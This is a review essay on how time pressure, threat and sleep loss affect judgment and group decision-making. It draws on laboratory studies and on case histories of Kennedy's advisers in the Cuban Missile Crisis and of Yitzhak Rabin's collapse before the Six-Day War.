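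In *Group Decision Making* (1999), Kelly and Steven Karau examined how time pressure affects groups whose members already have a preference. Before the discussion, they gave members of three-person groups information that led them to lean, weakly or strongly, towards the better or the worse option. The groups' choices depended heavily on these initial preferences, and time pressure could make a decision better or worse depending on them. Kelly and Karau attribute this to groups concentrating, under a deadline, on the information that seems most relevant to finishing the task. This helps when that information is enough to find the right answer, but does harm when only one member knows the important fact and nobody has thought to ask about it.

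On this account, if Kennedy had been forced to choose on the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, he would have been more likely to order an air strike, whether or not it was the best option, because several of his advisers favoured one at first.

Arie Kruglanski's theory of the *need for closure* offers another reason why hurried groups stay with their first idea. The need for closure is the wish for any definite answer over uncertainty, and it could lead to premature closure. Kruglanski and Donna Webster described two stages in which people *seize* on early information that suggests an answer, then *freeze* on that answer and resist anything that would reopen the question. Deadlines, noise and tiredness all increase the need because they make further thinking more burdensome or unpleasant.

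In an experiment published in 1983, Kruglanski and Tallie Freund gave people favourable and unfavourable information about a job candidate in different orders. Early information influenced the judgement more than later information did, and this effect was stronger under time pressure. It was weaker when people expected to have to justify their judgement, so hurried people can keep an open mind if they have a reason to.

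Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied how groups treat dissent. Israeli scout groups chose a site for a work camp while a member briefed by the researchers argued for the unpopular choice, either early in the discussion or close to the deadline. The others thought less of the dissenter when the objection came late. This matters for scrutiny because someone who has just found a flaw in a plan often has to raise it late. They may keep quiet to avoid annoying their colleagues, and the minutes will then show agreement despite private doubt.

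### Who gives way to whom?

In Hermann's simulations, authority contracted to fewer people in a crisis. One possible reason is that subordinates defer more under stress while leaders listen less. Driskell and Salas tested both possibilities in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991). Naval personnel made judgements with a partner of higher or lower status, with or without stress, and the experimenters recorded how often each person gave way when the partner disagreed.

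Under stress, lower-status members deferred more, but higher-status members also became more willing to accept what their partners told them. Stress seems to have made everyone less sure of their own judgement. A leader in that state may be easier for advisers to correct but also easier to mislead, and the subordinates who might correct the leader are also more inclined to agree.

The result concerns how people settle a disagreement that is already in the open. In real groups a subordinate first has to voice the disagreement, and Kruglanski's work gives some reason to doubt that they will. De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues (1999) studied groups negotiating how to divide a bonus. When members had a high need for closure, they pressed one another harder to conform, and a few people did more of the talking. A leader who is willing to listen to a wide range of advice may therefore hear only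 from the two or three people who dominate the meeting.

Driskell, Salas and Joan Johnston found in 1999 that stress also weakened team members' sense of working as a group. Members paid more attention to their own tasks and less to the team's, and the teams performed worse. In a crisis group, the foreign and defence ministers could each concentrate on their own plans and fail to notice that the two conflict.

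### Threat and rigidity

In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton drew together research on individuals, groups and organizations under threat. They argued that threat has similar effects at all three levels. People use less information, attending to fewer cues and relying on what they already believe. Control tightens as power moves to the top and procedures become more formal. Together these changes make people fall back on well-practised responses.

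Rigidity can help when the group has met the threat before, because the practised response will be quick and may be right. It is dangerous when the situation has changed in some important way and the group treats it as familiar. Staw and his colleagues also thought that groups would not always unite under threat. Members who blame an outside enemy and expect to win tend to rally round the leader, while those who expect to fail may quarrel and look for a new one.

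Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested the thesis in *Group Decision Making Under Threat* (1985), using 24 groups of management students who ran companies in a business game. Threatened groups used less information, as the thesis predicts, but control did not become more concentrated. In Hermann's earlier simulation, by contrast, authority did contract, but a fall in the search for information was not confirmed.

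The two studies measured different things, so neither refutes the other. Their results might also differ because the groups were organized differently. Hermann's players could pass a hard decision to the official in charge, but if a student team has no such person, no one is an obvious choice to take control. Either way, restricted information and constricted control seem to be separate effects, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the other.

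The effect of threat may also depend on how close the members are. Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) led some groups to expect public embarrassment if they performed poorly, and led some to see themselves as a close-knit team. Groups with both the threat and the team identity produced worse solutions than groups with only one of them. When groups with both were given an excuse for possible failure, their solutions improved. This suggests that the members were capable of solving the problem but had been protecting the group's image.

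The idea that threat makes people rigid also conflicts with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which predicts that people who face a probable loss will often gamble to avoid it instead of keeping to what they know. Both may be true of different decisions. A government that repeated a familiar argument for a very risky war would be thinking rigidly while choosing to gamble.

### From students to advisers

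Experience reduces the effects of a deadline for some people. In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall compared moves from ordinary chess games with moves from very fast ones. Playing fast lowered the quality of weaker players' moves more than stronger players'. Experts recognize a position and often think of a good move first, so their play suffers less when they have no time to examine others. Familiar clues may likewise explain why fast scanning worked in the radar task of Johnston, Driskell and Salas.

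Advisers have this advantage in some parts of their work. A general who has moved troops many times can probably judge quickly whether a timetable is realistic. Chess players play thousands of games and see within minutes whether a move was bad, but few ministers manage more than one or two confrontations that could lead to war, and they may never learn whether another choice would have turned out better. They may grow more confident over their years in office without getting better at managing such confrontations. They are also older than the students in most stress experiments, and laboratory stress does not appear to impair working memory in older adults.

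Staff make a larger difference. A hurried student has to choose between reading one more number and comparing the ones already seen, whereas a minister can send several people to examine different options at the same time. In principle, this removes much of the pressure to filter. But the group still has to discuss the results in a short meeting, where members' first preferences and impatience with late objections can determine which results they consider. Staff also filter some of the information before the minister sees it, because they have to decide what to leave out of a two-page brief.

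Stress does not always make decisions worse, even among students. Shields and colleagues cite work by Shields (2016) in which stress improved decisions. When stress does harm decisions, the experiments may exaggerate the effect because the students are inexperienced, or understate it because the threats are mild. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which parts of a decision are vulnerable than to how badly a real group will perform.

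These experiments are a poor guide to whether a crisis group will check its sources, because Payne's students could trust every payoff on the screen and Keinan's could trust that one of the answers was correct. If Payne's students had been told that a few of the numbers might be false, they would have had to divide their fifteen seconds between comparing the gambles and deciding which numbers to believe.

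## What does lack of sleep do to judgment?

The deadlines in those experiments were seconds or minutes long, but an international crisis can last many nights. George's review of stress left out lack of sleep. Sleep researchers have studied it closely, mostly by keeping young volunteers awake in a laboratory and giving them simple tests. Sleep loss reliably makes people slower and less attentive. Its effects on judgment are less consistent and seem to depend on whether the situation changes while the person is deciding.

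### Time awake and time of day

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe two processes that set how alert a person is. One is a pressure to sleep, which builds up during waking and drains away during sleep. The other is a daily rhythm, driven by a clock in the brain, that pushes the person to stay awake. This push is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning. As a rough approximation:

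alertness = push to stay awake − pressure to sleep

On a normal day, the pressure to sleep and the body clock's push to stay awake rise together and largely cancel out, so people stay about equally alert until bedtime. When someone works through the night, the pressure is high before dawn but the push has faded. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, volunteers who had been up for 21 hours by early morning were sleepier, slower, less attentive and in a worse mood.

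Van Dongen and Dinges report an experiment in which 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours. Every two hours they took a ten-minute test in which they had to respond quickly whenever a signal appeared, and a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. The men had more lapses with each day awake, but they always did worse at night than in the daytime. So an adviser who can hardly follow a discussion at five in the morning may do better at noon, despite seven more hours without sleep, and then do worse than ever the following night. A group that thinks it has got through the worst by lunchtime may have only reached the favourable part of the daily cycle.

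Travel across time zones also disrupts the body clock. An envoy who flies from Israel to Washington, as Abba Eban did in May 1967, arrives still on Israeli time and may need several days to adjust. Leaders may also have to make decisions moments after a phone call wakes them. People think less well just after waking, especially at night and when they are already short of sleep.

### One sleepless night or many short ones

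Researchers distinguish *total sleep deprivation*, which means no sleep for at least one night, from *sleep restriction*, which means too little sleep on several nights in a row. The review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* notes that most laboratory work has used total deprivation, partly because it produces large effects quickly. Advisers in a long crisis probably have more short nights than sleepless ones, so the less common studies of sleep restriction are more relevant to them.

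In the best-known experiment on short nights, reported in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen et al. (2003) assigned healthy adults aged 21 to 38 to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, and kept another group awake for three nights. The four- and six-hour groups got steadily worse on all the tests of thinking and attention. After two weeks of six hours or less, their deficits matched those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. On the reaction test, the four-hour group came close to the daytime level of people who had been awake for 88 hours.

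People's ratings of their own sleepiness rose when the short nights began but increased only a little after that, even as their performance kept falling. People sleeping four hours a night did not rate themselves significantly sleepier than those sleeping six.

Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps four hours is awake for 20, about 4.2 hours over that threshold. Ten such nights add up to about 42 hours of extra waking, and ten nights of six hours add up to about 22. These figures are approximate, but they show why one short night may do little harm while a week of short nights does a lot. However, for each hour of sleep lost, staying up all night impaired people more than a series of short nights did.

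Earlier experiments often found that people coped well with short nights. Van Dongen and colleagues pointed out that many of those researchers let participants go home, where they could nap or drink coffee. This is a good explanation for the conflicting results. But ministers and advisers can drink coffee too, so the strict experiment, which gave participants no way to compensate, may exaggerate how much short nights affect them.

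Lack of sleep can also hold performance back without making it decline. In the same experiment, people did sums every day. Those who spent eight hours in bed improved with practice over the two weeks, while those who spent four hours hardly improved. Without the rested group for comparison, the short nights could have seemed harmless. A crisis group also gets practice as the days pass, so even if its memos are no worse on the tenth day than on the second, they might be worse than what rested people with the same experience would have written.

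People recover faster from a single long period awake than from weeks of short nights. After 88 hours awake, the young men were almost back to normal after two nights with seven hours in bed. After two weeks of restriction, two nights of eight hours seemed to bring only partial recovery, although this might be due to a few especially vulnerable people. Speed can return before accuracy. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then spent three hours in bed. The next day they reacted as quickly as before the sleep loss but made more errors, including failures to hold back a wrong response. They recovered fully only after a night of eight hours. An adviser who returns after three hours' rest may therefore seem sharper than they are.

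### Following rules and handling surprise

We can't infer much about how someone will judge an ultimatum from how slowly they react to a flashing light. For a long time, sleep researchers thought that complex decisions were fairly safe from sleep loss, because tired people did worst on dull, repetitive tests and recovered much of their performance when the task was more interesting or carried a reward. A crisis is not dull, so one might expect ministers to make up for lost sleep by trying harder.

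Harrison and Horne (2000) challenged this view in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*. They agreed that tired people can still do *convergent* tasks, which involve using logic or known rules to reach a single answer. But they argued that even one night without sleep harms *divergent* thinking, which people need to invent a response, revise a plan or deal with something unexpected. The table lists some of the studies behind their argument.

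| Task | Time without sleep | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests and reading comprehension | Up to two nights | No loss |
| War game: tracking and interception | 30 to 60 hours | No loss |
| War game: planning ahead and weighing costs against benefits | 30 hours | Substantially worse |
| Producing ideas spontaneously | Two nights | Markedly worse |
| Planning that required dropping a method that had worked before | One night | Worse, with people repeating the old method |

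The war games came from a 1964 study by Robert Wilkinson, who thought his naval participants had lost interest in the planning game. Harrison and Horne's explanation was that the game required people to look ahead. Wilkinson's results fit both explanations.

Their own experiment was a better test. They used *Masterplanner*, a business game for training managers, in which players try to promote a product and dominate its market. Every hour, players review the results of their last decisions and make new ones. The game gets harder as the market fills up, and imaginative play brings the largest gains. The participants also took a half-hour critical reasoning test that required them to understand a lot of complicated written material.

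After 36 hours without sleep, the players went bankrupt or nearly did. They kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier and put more effort into parts of the business that made no difference. Rested players were doing well enough to continue. Yet the sleepless players did as well as usual on the critical reasoning test. They could still take in the facts, so they probably didn't fail in the game because of poor basic understanding.

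This result is important for crisis research because it suggests that a tired official might summarize the intelligence correctly and still recommend last week's policy. Of the five kinds of narrowing, Harrison and Horne's evidence points most clearly to people generating fewer options. The players' reliance on old decisions also resembles the reliance on familiar solutions that George described in people under acute stress, although nobody had threatened the players.

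Harrison and Horne attributed the pattern to the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that deals with novelty, planning and distraction. They thought lack of sleep would affect this region first because it is probably the part of the cortex that works hardest during waking. In 1999, however, Binks and colleagues reported that a short period of sleep loss did not selectively impair abilities that depend on it. Harrison and Horne replied that the tests, designed to detect brain damage, were too easy for university students. That may well be right, but the same objection could be made to almost any test that sleepless people pass, so researchers defending the theory need to say in advance which tests are hard enough.

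Harrison and Horne also report that sleep-deprived people recognized recent events but could not say when they had happened. An adviser in that state might remember both a threat and an offer from the other government but not which came later, and the reply could depend on the order.

In 1975 Anders Kjellberg gave people number puzzles after a sleepless night, with no time limit. He told only half the participants that a few of the puzzles had no solution. Those who knew spent less time on the task and attempted or completed fewer puzzles, even among the easy ones. The same warning had no such effect on rested people. Kjellberg concluded that sleep loss makes people quick to decide that effort is futile. If so, a tired minister may give up hope of finding a better option after a setback that a rested one would have worked through. In Janis and Mann's model, that loss of hope leads to defensive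 avoidance, so fatigue could cause a poor search for options without fear starting the process.

### When the rules reverse

*Feedback Blunting* (2015) describes an experiment that Paul Whitney and colleagues at Washington State University designed around one part of real decisions, finding out that something no longer works. Twenty-six adults lived in a laboratory for six days, and the researchers kept 13 of them awake for 62 hours. Everyone took the tests at the start, after the sleepless group's second night awake, and after two nights of recovery.

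In the main task described in Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, people saw numbers one at a time and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. Responding to some numbers won pretend money and responding to others lost it, and people had to learn from the results which were which. Then the researchers swapped the winning and losing numbers without warning. Rested people caught on after 8 to 16 numbers, but the sleep-deprived group still had almost no success after 40.

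Those people had more lapses of attention, but the lapses did not account for their failure to adapt. They did about as well as usual on a test of searching through items held in memory. People's skin normally sweats slightly more when they react emotionally, but theirs responded less when they saw the results of their choices. Whitney and colleagues suggested that a sleepless person may notice an error but feel it less, or may not connect it with the choice that caused it. The second idea resembles the account in *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, which compares sleepless people with amnesia patients because both reason logically but have trouble linking their choices with the outcomes.

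The task moved much faster than a cabinet meeting, and few ministers stay awake for 62 hours. The sleepless group had also found the first rule harder to learn, so their difficulties began before the reversal. Ferguson quotes one of the researchers as saying that a sleep-deprived person's brain "simply can't process feedback", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

In *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation* (2017), Whitney, Hinson and colleagues kept 34 people awake for 31.5 hours and let another 15 sleep. People saw pairs of letters and at first had to click the left button when A came before X, and the right button for every other pair. Later the researchers *told* them that the left button was now for B before Y. The table shows how often people clicked the left button after the change.

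| Pair | Correct button | Left clicks, rested | Left clicks, sleepless |
|---|---|---|---|
| B then Y (the new target) | Left | 94.8% | 85.0% |
| A then X (the old target) | Right | 1.3% | 10.9% |
| A then Y | Right | 3.7% | 15.8% |
| B then X | Right | 19.7% | 23.1% |

The sleep-deprived people had learned the new rule, since they got the new target right 85 per cent of the time. But they still responded to the old target about eight times as often as rested people did. In a crisis group, an adviser who has heard that the opponent's ships have turned back might repeat the news correctly and still argue from a plan that assumed the ships would keep coming.

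Whitney and colleagues also compared people with different versions of a gene related to dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to communicate. Without sleep, people with one version adapted to the new rule fairly well but had as much trouble staying attentive as the others. This suggests that lapses of attention and inflexible thinking have partly separate causes. However, the study split only 34 people into three genetic groups, so the result needs repeating.

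Feedback seems to matter in other forms of sleep loss too. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* found that people used bad results differently after only eight hours of deprivation, while their alertness and mood did not consistently decline until 15 to 20 hours. Repeated short nights may have a more selective effect. In *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, participants still responded to rewards but put less effort into combining results over time, a pattern called "reward-chasing". A government that behaved like this might treat one conciliatory message as proof that its policy was working and give little weight to the five hostile ones before it.

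### The same attitudes, based on different information

Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, found that sleep loss did not make people take more risks whatever the task. They tested 29 people at the National University of Singapore, once after a night's sleep and once after a night awake. In each of several hundred choices, people could take a guaranteed sum of money or accept a gamble. Some gambles involved gains and others losses, and sometimes the odds were unknown.

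After the sleepless night, people were no more or less willing to take risks than before. Neither their attitude to unknown odds nor the weight they gave to losses changed significantly. Rested or not, they gave a possible loss about twice as much weight as a gain of the same size.

The information they used did change, but only for gains. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 25 per cent chance of $50. The gamble is worth $12.50 on average, so a person who works this out will probably take it. Another person may look only at the 25 per cent and keep the $5. The second method takes less effort but earns less over many choices. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in people's choices each kind of information could explain.

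| Information | Gains, rested | Gains, sleepless | Losses, rested | Losses, sleepless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the gamble compared with the certain sum | 19% | 15% | 40% | 38% |
| Probability of winning | 19% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Both together | 38% | 38% | 43% | 42% |

For gains, sleep-deprived people relied less on the calculation and more on the number they could read off the screen. Payne's students made a similar but larger shift under a deadline, whereas nobody was hurrying these people. They used as much information in total as before, which counts against the idea that sleep loss makes people ignore available information. People compared values more carefully when they could lose money, and sleep loss did not significantly change this. It is unclear why, but possible losses may have made them willing to do the calculation even when tired. If this is true outside the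 laboratory, a tired group might examine a plan's dangers carefully but its benefits more superficially.

These results seem to conflict with an earlier experiment by Harrison and Horne. Their participants drew 120 cards from four packs, some of which offered large rewards but lost money in the long run. Rested people learned to avoid those packs, while sleep-deprived people kept choosing them despite heavy losses. These participants had to discover the odds from their own wins and losses, whereas the Singapore participants saw the sums and odds on a screen and did not learn the result of any gamble until the study was over. Sleep-deprived people may therefore keep making losing choices because they do not learn from their losses, not because they like risk more. However, with only 29 participants, the Singapore study could have missed a small change in attitude to risk.

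The wider evidence is mixed. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, with 2,276 participants. Sixteen found that sleep loss made decisions worse and six found no significant effect. Three of those six used economic choices, such as whether to wait for a larger reward. People who lost one hour a night for several nights did as well as rested people. Two studies found that several short nights did more harm than one sleepless night. In one of them, only the short nights made people take more risks. Ferrara and colleagues found that men took more risks after sleep loss and women took fewer, so the effects would partly cancel out in an average over both.

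The reviewers did not combine the results statistically, so the count of sixteen to six does not measure how large the effect is. The count also depends on how one classifies each study. The reviewers put the Singapore experiment among the six with no significant effect because they were looking for changes in preference, even though the participants had changed how they chose. Someone interested in scrutiny would have put it among the sixteen.

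Lack of sleep impairs only some parts of attention. Tucker et al. (2009), in *The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect*, found that sleep-deprived people could prepare a response over a few seconds as well as usual, but could not stay attentive over several minutes. A tired adviser might answer a direct question promptly but miss the middle of a long briefing.

People also differ considerably in how much sleep loss impairs them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) report in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* that these differences behave like a stable trait. An experimental average is therefore a poor guide to how a group of six ministers will cope. After a bad night, one may be nearly normal and another almost useless, and the one still talking at three in the morning might dominate the discussion without having the best judgment.

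### Skipping the instructions

None of these experiments directly measured whether tired people check their sources. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* (Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues, 2018) came closer, using everyday tasks to compare 20 students who had stayed up all night with 19 who had slept at home. One task used a sheet with instructions, a passage and four questions. Anyone who read the instructions knew to answer only the last question. Ninety per cent of the sleepless students answered all four, compared with 58 per cent of the others.

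The researchers also showed the students a 35-page article for half a minute. On average, the sleepless students thought it would take 129 minutes to read, and the others thought 77. The two groups' estimates of its page count did not differ significantly, so the sleepless students expected reading it to be more work even though they did not think it was longer. An official who feels this way about a long report may rely on the summary and so miss any doubts that appear only in the full text.

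In another task, students rated an ugly refrigerator that came with a favourable review. Sleepless students gave it 3.4 out of 5 for quality and the others gave it 4.2, so the sleepless students seem to have given more weight to appearance and less to the review. But the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of an attractive refrigerator with a bad review.

The study suggests that tired people may check less because checking seems like more work, even when they are capable of it. However, tasks involving refrigerators and homework sheets differ greatly from assessing intelligence reports, and with nothing at stake, most of the students who had slept skipped the instructions too. Those students had also slept less than six hours on average, so the comparison may understate the difference between sleepless and well-rested people. Separate experiments have examined whether tired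 people also rely more on advisers or machines.

### Tired teams

A group might suffer less from sleep loss than its members would alone, because colleagues can catch one another's mistakes, but this depends on communication, which sleep loss also affects. Harrison and Horne describe an experiment by Ellen Bard and colleagues in which pairs of people in separate rooms spoke by radio. Each person had a version of the same map, but only one version showed the route, and its owner had to describe it so that the partner could draw it. Over 64 hours without sleep, the pairs volunteered less information and were less successful at the task. Harrison and Horne suggest that tired people may be less willing to offer details or less aware that others need them.

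Small teams of soldiers had similar difficulties in a simulated artillery operation run by Louis Banderet and colleagues, in which they worked for up to 80 hours without a break. After about 36 hours, the soldiers lost track of critical tasks, stopped adding new information to their maps and put off work they had previously done at once. Diana Haslam found that a few junior officers on exercises stopped leading and concentrated on their own survival, and that patrols became less willing to plan ahead. Observers in other experiments have described irritability, impatience and silly humour. Any of these could make it harder to object late in a meeting, when Kruglanski and Webster's scouts already tended to resent objections.

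The artillery teams had well-practised roles but failed to update the maps, which fits Harrison and Horne's view that people can keep up a routine while losing track of changes. Banderet and colleagues did not report how the men interacted, so nobody can tell whether the men caught some of each other's errors or accepted them. Much of this research has the same limitation.

In a 1986 NASA study by Clayton Foushee and colleagues, airline crews who came to a flight simulator straight from several days of duty were more tired than crews who had been resting, but they flew better. Foushee's team explained that the tired crews had just been working together and had learned to coordinate, while many of the rested pilots had not recently flown with one another.

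The study shows that replacing a tired team with rested strangers can make things worse. It does not show that fatigue is harmless, because the tired crews would presumably have flown even better with sleep. Members of a crisis group get used to each other in the same way over a week of meetings. But pilots have set roles and follow written procedures, and that kind of work holds up best under sleep loss. Familiarity may help a cabinet less when it has to invent an option or abandon a plan everyone has agreed on.

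### Do tired people know they are impaired?

Research conflicts on whether people can tell when sleep loss is harming their judgment. If they can, they could hand over to someone else or check their work twice. In the two-week experiment, people's ratings of their own sleepiness stopped keeping up with their declining performance, and Whitney and colleagues likewise write that people tend to underestimate the effect of sleep loss. But Harrison and Horne cite David Dinges and Nancy Kribbs, who argued that people taking a simple attention test knew they were doing badly even after 64 hours awake. In a 1997 experiment by Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau, sleepless people who had taken a placebo also judged their decline realistically.

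Part of the conflict probably comes from whether people were asked how sleepy they felt or how well they did. Someone could get used to feeling sleepy and still judge their performance accurately. The kind of sleep loss matters too. A person who has been up for two nights has an obvious reason to suspect a problem, while someone who has slept five hours a night for ten days may have come to regard that condition as normal.

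The type of task may matter most. People can usually tell that they were slow in a reaction test, but a bad decision in a negotiation may look reasonable for days. Harrison and Horne noted in 2000 that nobody had studied how well sleepless people monitor themselves on complex tasks. The nearest evidence was their own memory experiment, in which sleepless people were more confident than rested people when their answers were ambiguous. But Mark Blagrove had found that sleepless people were less confident when questioned about an event they had witnessed. Sleep loss may therefore raise or lower confidence depending on the situation, and confidence would be a poor guide to whether the person is right either way.

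People who know that lack of sleep is impairing them may still be unable to correct for it. Dinges and Kribbs's participants realized that they were doing badly and tried harder, but by 64 hours awake this no longer helped. An adviser who knows can at least ask a colleague to read a draft. In a long crisis, an adviser's assurance that he or she is fine is weak evidence, because people who slept too little for two weeks stopped feeling sleepier even as their performance kept getting worse.

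Other people may be better able to judge how tired someone is. In another of Harrison and Horne's experiments, participants read a dramatic story aloud before and after 36 hours without sleep. Listeners who knew nothing about the experiment heard more fatigue in the later readings, and the voices had become flatter. An adviser's colleagues could notice the same signs, but in a crisis they have usually been up just as late.

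## What happened to advisers in crises that lasted days?

Some advisers noticed that a colleague could no longer cope, though they had been up just as late themselves, and a few described it afterwards. Most of those few had a reputation to protect or a rival to damage, and some spoke decades later. Their accounts are good evidence that people became exhausted, but they only weakly support the claim that exhaustion made a group check less.

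### The first days of October 1962

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote the fullest account by a member of President Kennedy's group in *Thirteen Days* (1969), a memoir published after his death. He recalled that when the group first met, on Tuesday, 16 October, most members thought an air strike on the missile sites was the only possible course, while a small minority saw no need to act at all. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* reports a similar recollection by Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, who wrote that a limited strike appealed to almost everyone at first, including the president on Tuesday and Wednesday.

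The list of options grew over the next few days. Members began discussing a blockade on Tuesday afternoon, and by Wednesday Robert McNamara was its strongest advocate. He later reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a strike on the missiles alone, which had seemed quick and limited, was impractical. They thought a strike would have to cover every military installation in Cuba and would eventually lead to an invasion. Members also proposed warning Khrushchev a day before an attack, writing to Castro, or dropping leaflets that listed the targets, but abandoned all these ideas. On Saturday Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested giving up the American missiles in Turkey and Italy and the naval base at Guantanamo Bay, but the president rejected this.

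The group also kept re-examining its options. A majority favoured the blockade by Thursday night, but when they explained it to the president, his questions unsettled them again, and some went from supporting an air attack to supporting no action. On Friday members split up to write rival plans, then exchanged and criticized them and wrote replies. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recalled in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas Schoenbaum* (Dean Rusk Oral History Collection, 1985) that each working group found good arguments against its own proposal, and he confirmed that none had examined doing nothing.

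Robert Kennedy believed that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a much riskier course. This is speculation, but one episode supports it. On Monday, 22 October, the president told the leaders of Congress about the missiles, and many of them called for an attack or an invasion. The president remarked afterwards that the advisers had reacted much the same way on the first Tuesday. The congressional leaders had probably slept better than the advisers, but they had only just heard of the missiles, while the advisers had been arguing about them for six days. The comparison is rough, since the congressional leaders did not have to decide and an election was two weeks away. Still, it suggests that extra days can help a group search for options even as they tire its members.

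### Who says that Kennedy's advisers were exhausted?

Robert Kennedy dated the first signs to Friday, 19 October, the fourth day, when "the strain and the hours without sleep were beginning to take their toll". He mentioned impatience and fits of anger, and wrote elsewhere that some members appeared to lose their "judgment and stability". By Saturday, 27 October, he wrote, some members were near exhaustion and the group could hardly communicate. Sorensen wrote in 1964 that he had seen "how brutally physical and mental fatigue can numb the good sense" of normally articulate men. In 1984 a former high official told George that two important members, whom he did not name, had become passive and unable to do their jobs, and that others had taken over their duties.

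These witnesses are less independent than they look, because Sorensen edited *Thirteen Days*. In the same passage, Robert Kennedy blamed both lack of sleep and the burden of giving advice that could destroy the human race if it was wrong, so his account does not separate fatigue from fear. George's informant spoke 22 years after the event. The president's admirers also had a reason to emphasize the ordeal, since it made the outcome more impressive. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* says the memoirists sometimes knowingly deceived readers on crucial matters. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviews how historians moved from the early story of brilliant management to one of misconceptions, last-minute compromise and luck.

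Historians can check the memoirs against recordings. Sheldon Stern, then historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the tapes of its White House meetings. In an article for History News Network, he concludes that nobody should still treat the memoir *Thirteen Days* as a reliable account of those meetings. He recalls in another article for the site, *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, that he had assumed the usual accounts, especially that memoir, were basically accurate. The US National Archives' Prologue Magazine also reports that the recordings contradicted many advisers' recollections.

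The tapes are more reliable than Robert Kennedy's memoir where both cover the same meeting. But Kennedy wrote that tempers frayed at the State Department on 19 October, and Stern listened to recordings of White House meetings, which can't confirm or refute that account. Tapes also reveal little about people who said little, as George's two passive members presumably did.

An adviser may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to stress. Rusk did not join any of the working groups, because he wanted to hear from all of them before making his own recommendation. He also missed many discussions because he and the president kept their public appointments so as not to alarm the country. George does not identify Rusk as one of the two men, but a colleague could easily have mistaken such restraint for an inability to cope. Rusk thought the emotion in *Thirteen Days* was largely Robert Kennedy's own,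 because this was Kennedy's first serious crisis. Rusk's memory was also imperfect, since he placed the group's first meeting on a Monday.

The group's behaviour on 27 October is hard to interpret. When members heard that an American U-2 had been shot down over Cuba, they agreed almost unanimously to attack the anti-aircraft missile sites the next morning. They may have seized on one option because they were exhausted, or they may just have been following their plan, since they had agreed four days earlier to destroy a site if a U-2 was lost. The situation had also worsened. One participant told the broadcaster WGBH that the hawks were gaining because the blockade seemed to have failed.

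By Robert Kennedy's account, the group almost rushed into an attack on a day when some of its members were close to exhaustion. The president held the group back and asked for proof that the plane had not simply crashed. That same day, the group also found a new way to answer Khrushchev, who had sent one letter offering a deal and then another with harder terms. After a long argument, the president sent Robert Kennedy and Sorensen to another room to draft a reply to the first letter, and they returned with one 45 minutes later.

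### Rabin's missing day

In May 1967, during the crisis that led to the Six-Day War, Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli army's chief of staff, left his post for about a day and a half. The people involved disagree about why he left and how well he recovered.

The story became public in 1974, a day before the Labor Party chose Rabin as its leader. It came from Ezer Weizman, an opposition politician who had been Rabin's deputy. According to JTA's *Rabin Will Try to Form New Coalition Along Lines of Outgoing One*, Weizman said that Rabin felt unable to carry the burden and asked him to take command. Weizman said he refused, but agreed to issue orders without Rabin's confirmation after the army's chief medical officer told him that Rabin had acute anxiety and was taking tranquillizers. He also claimed that Rabin could not make decisions during the war that followed. Rabin replied that he had been away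 from the evening of 23 May to the morning of 25 May to rest after the exhausting work of preparing for war. Ariel Sharon, a leader of Weizman's party, called the charges unfounded.

Rabin gave a fuller account during the 1992 election campaign, when opponents were saying that he could not function under pressure. JTA's *Rabin Admits He Had a Breakdown As Parties Agree to Stop Heckling* reports that he admitted to a brief "breakdown". His wife had insisted that he rest, an army doctor gave him a sedative, and he slept for 24 hours. *This leader had a complete nervous breakdown during the Six-Day War*, on the popular military website We Are The Mighty, quotes him as telling an Israeli journalist that he felt guilty for leading the country into war. He said he had hardly eaten for nine days, had not slept and had smoked non-stop. The Jerusalem Post's *The POSTman Knocks Twice*, an opinion piece,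 says he smoked 70 cigarettes a day and that some people have blamed nicotine poisoning for the breakdown.

Rabin's condition could have come from lack of sleep, hunger, nicotine, anxiety or all of them. Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran on 23 May, the day he withdrew, so the threat grew just as his exhaustion peaked. His long sleep suggests that he badly needed sleep, but he had also taken a sedative. Rabin had a reason to blame overwork, which was less embarrassing for a general than anxiety, and Weizman had one to make the episode sound as bad as possible.

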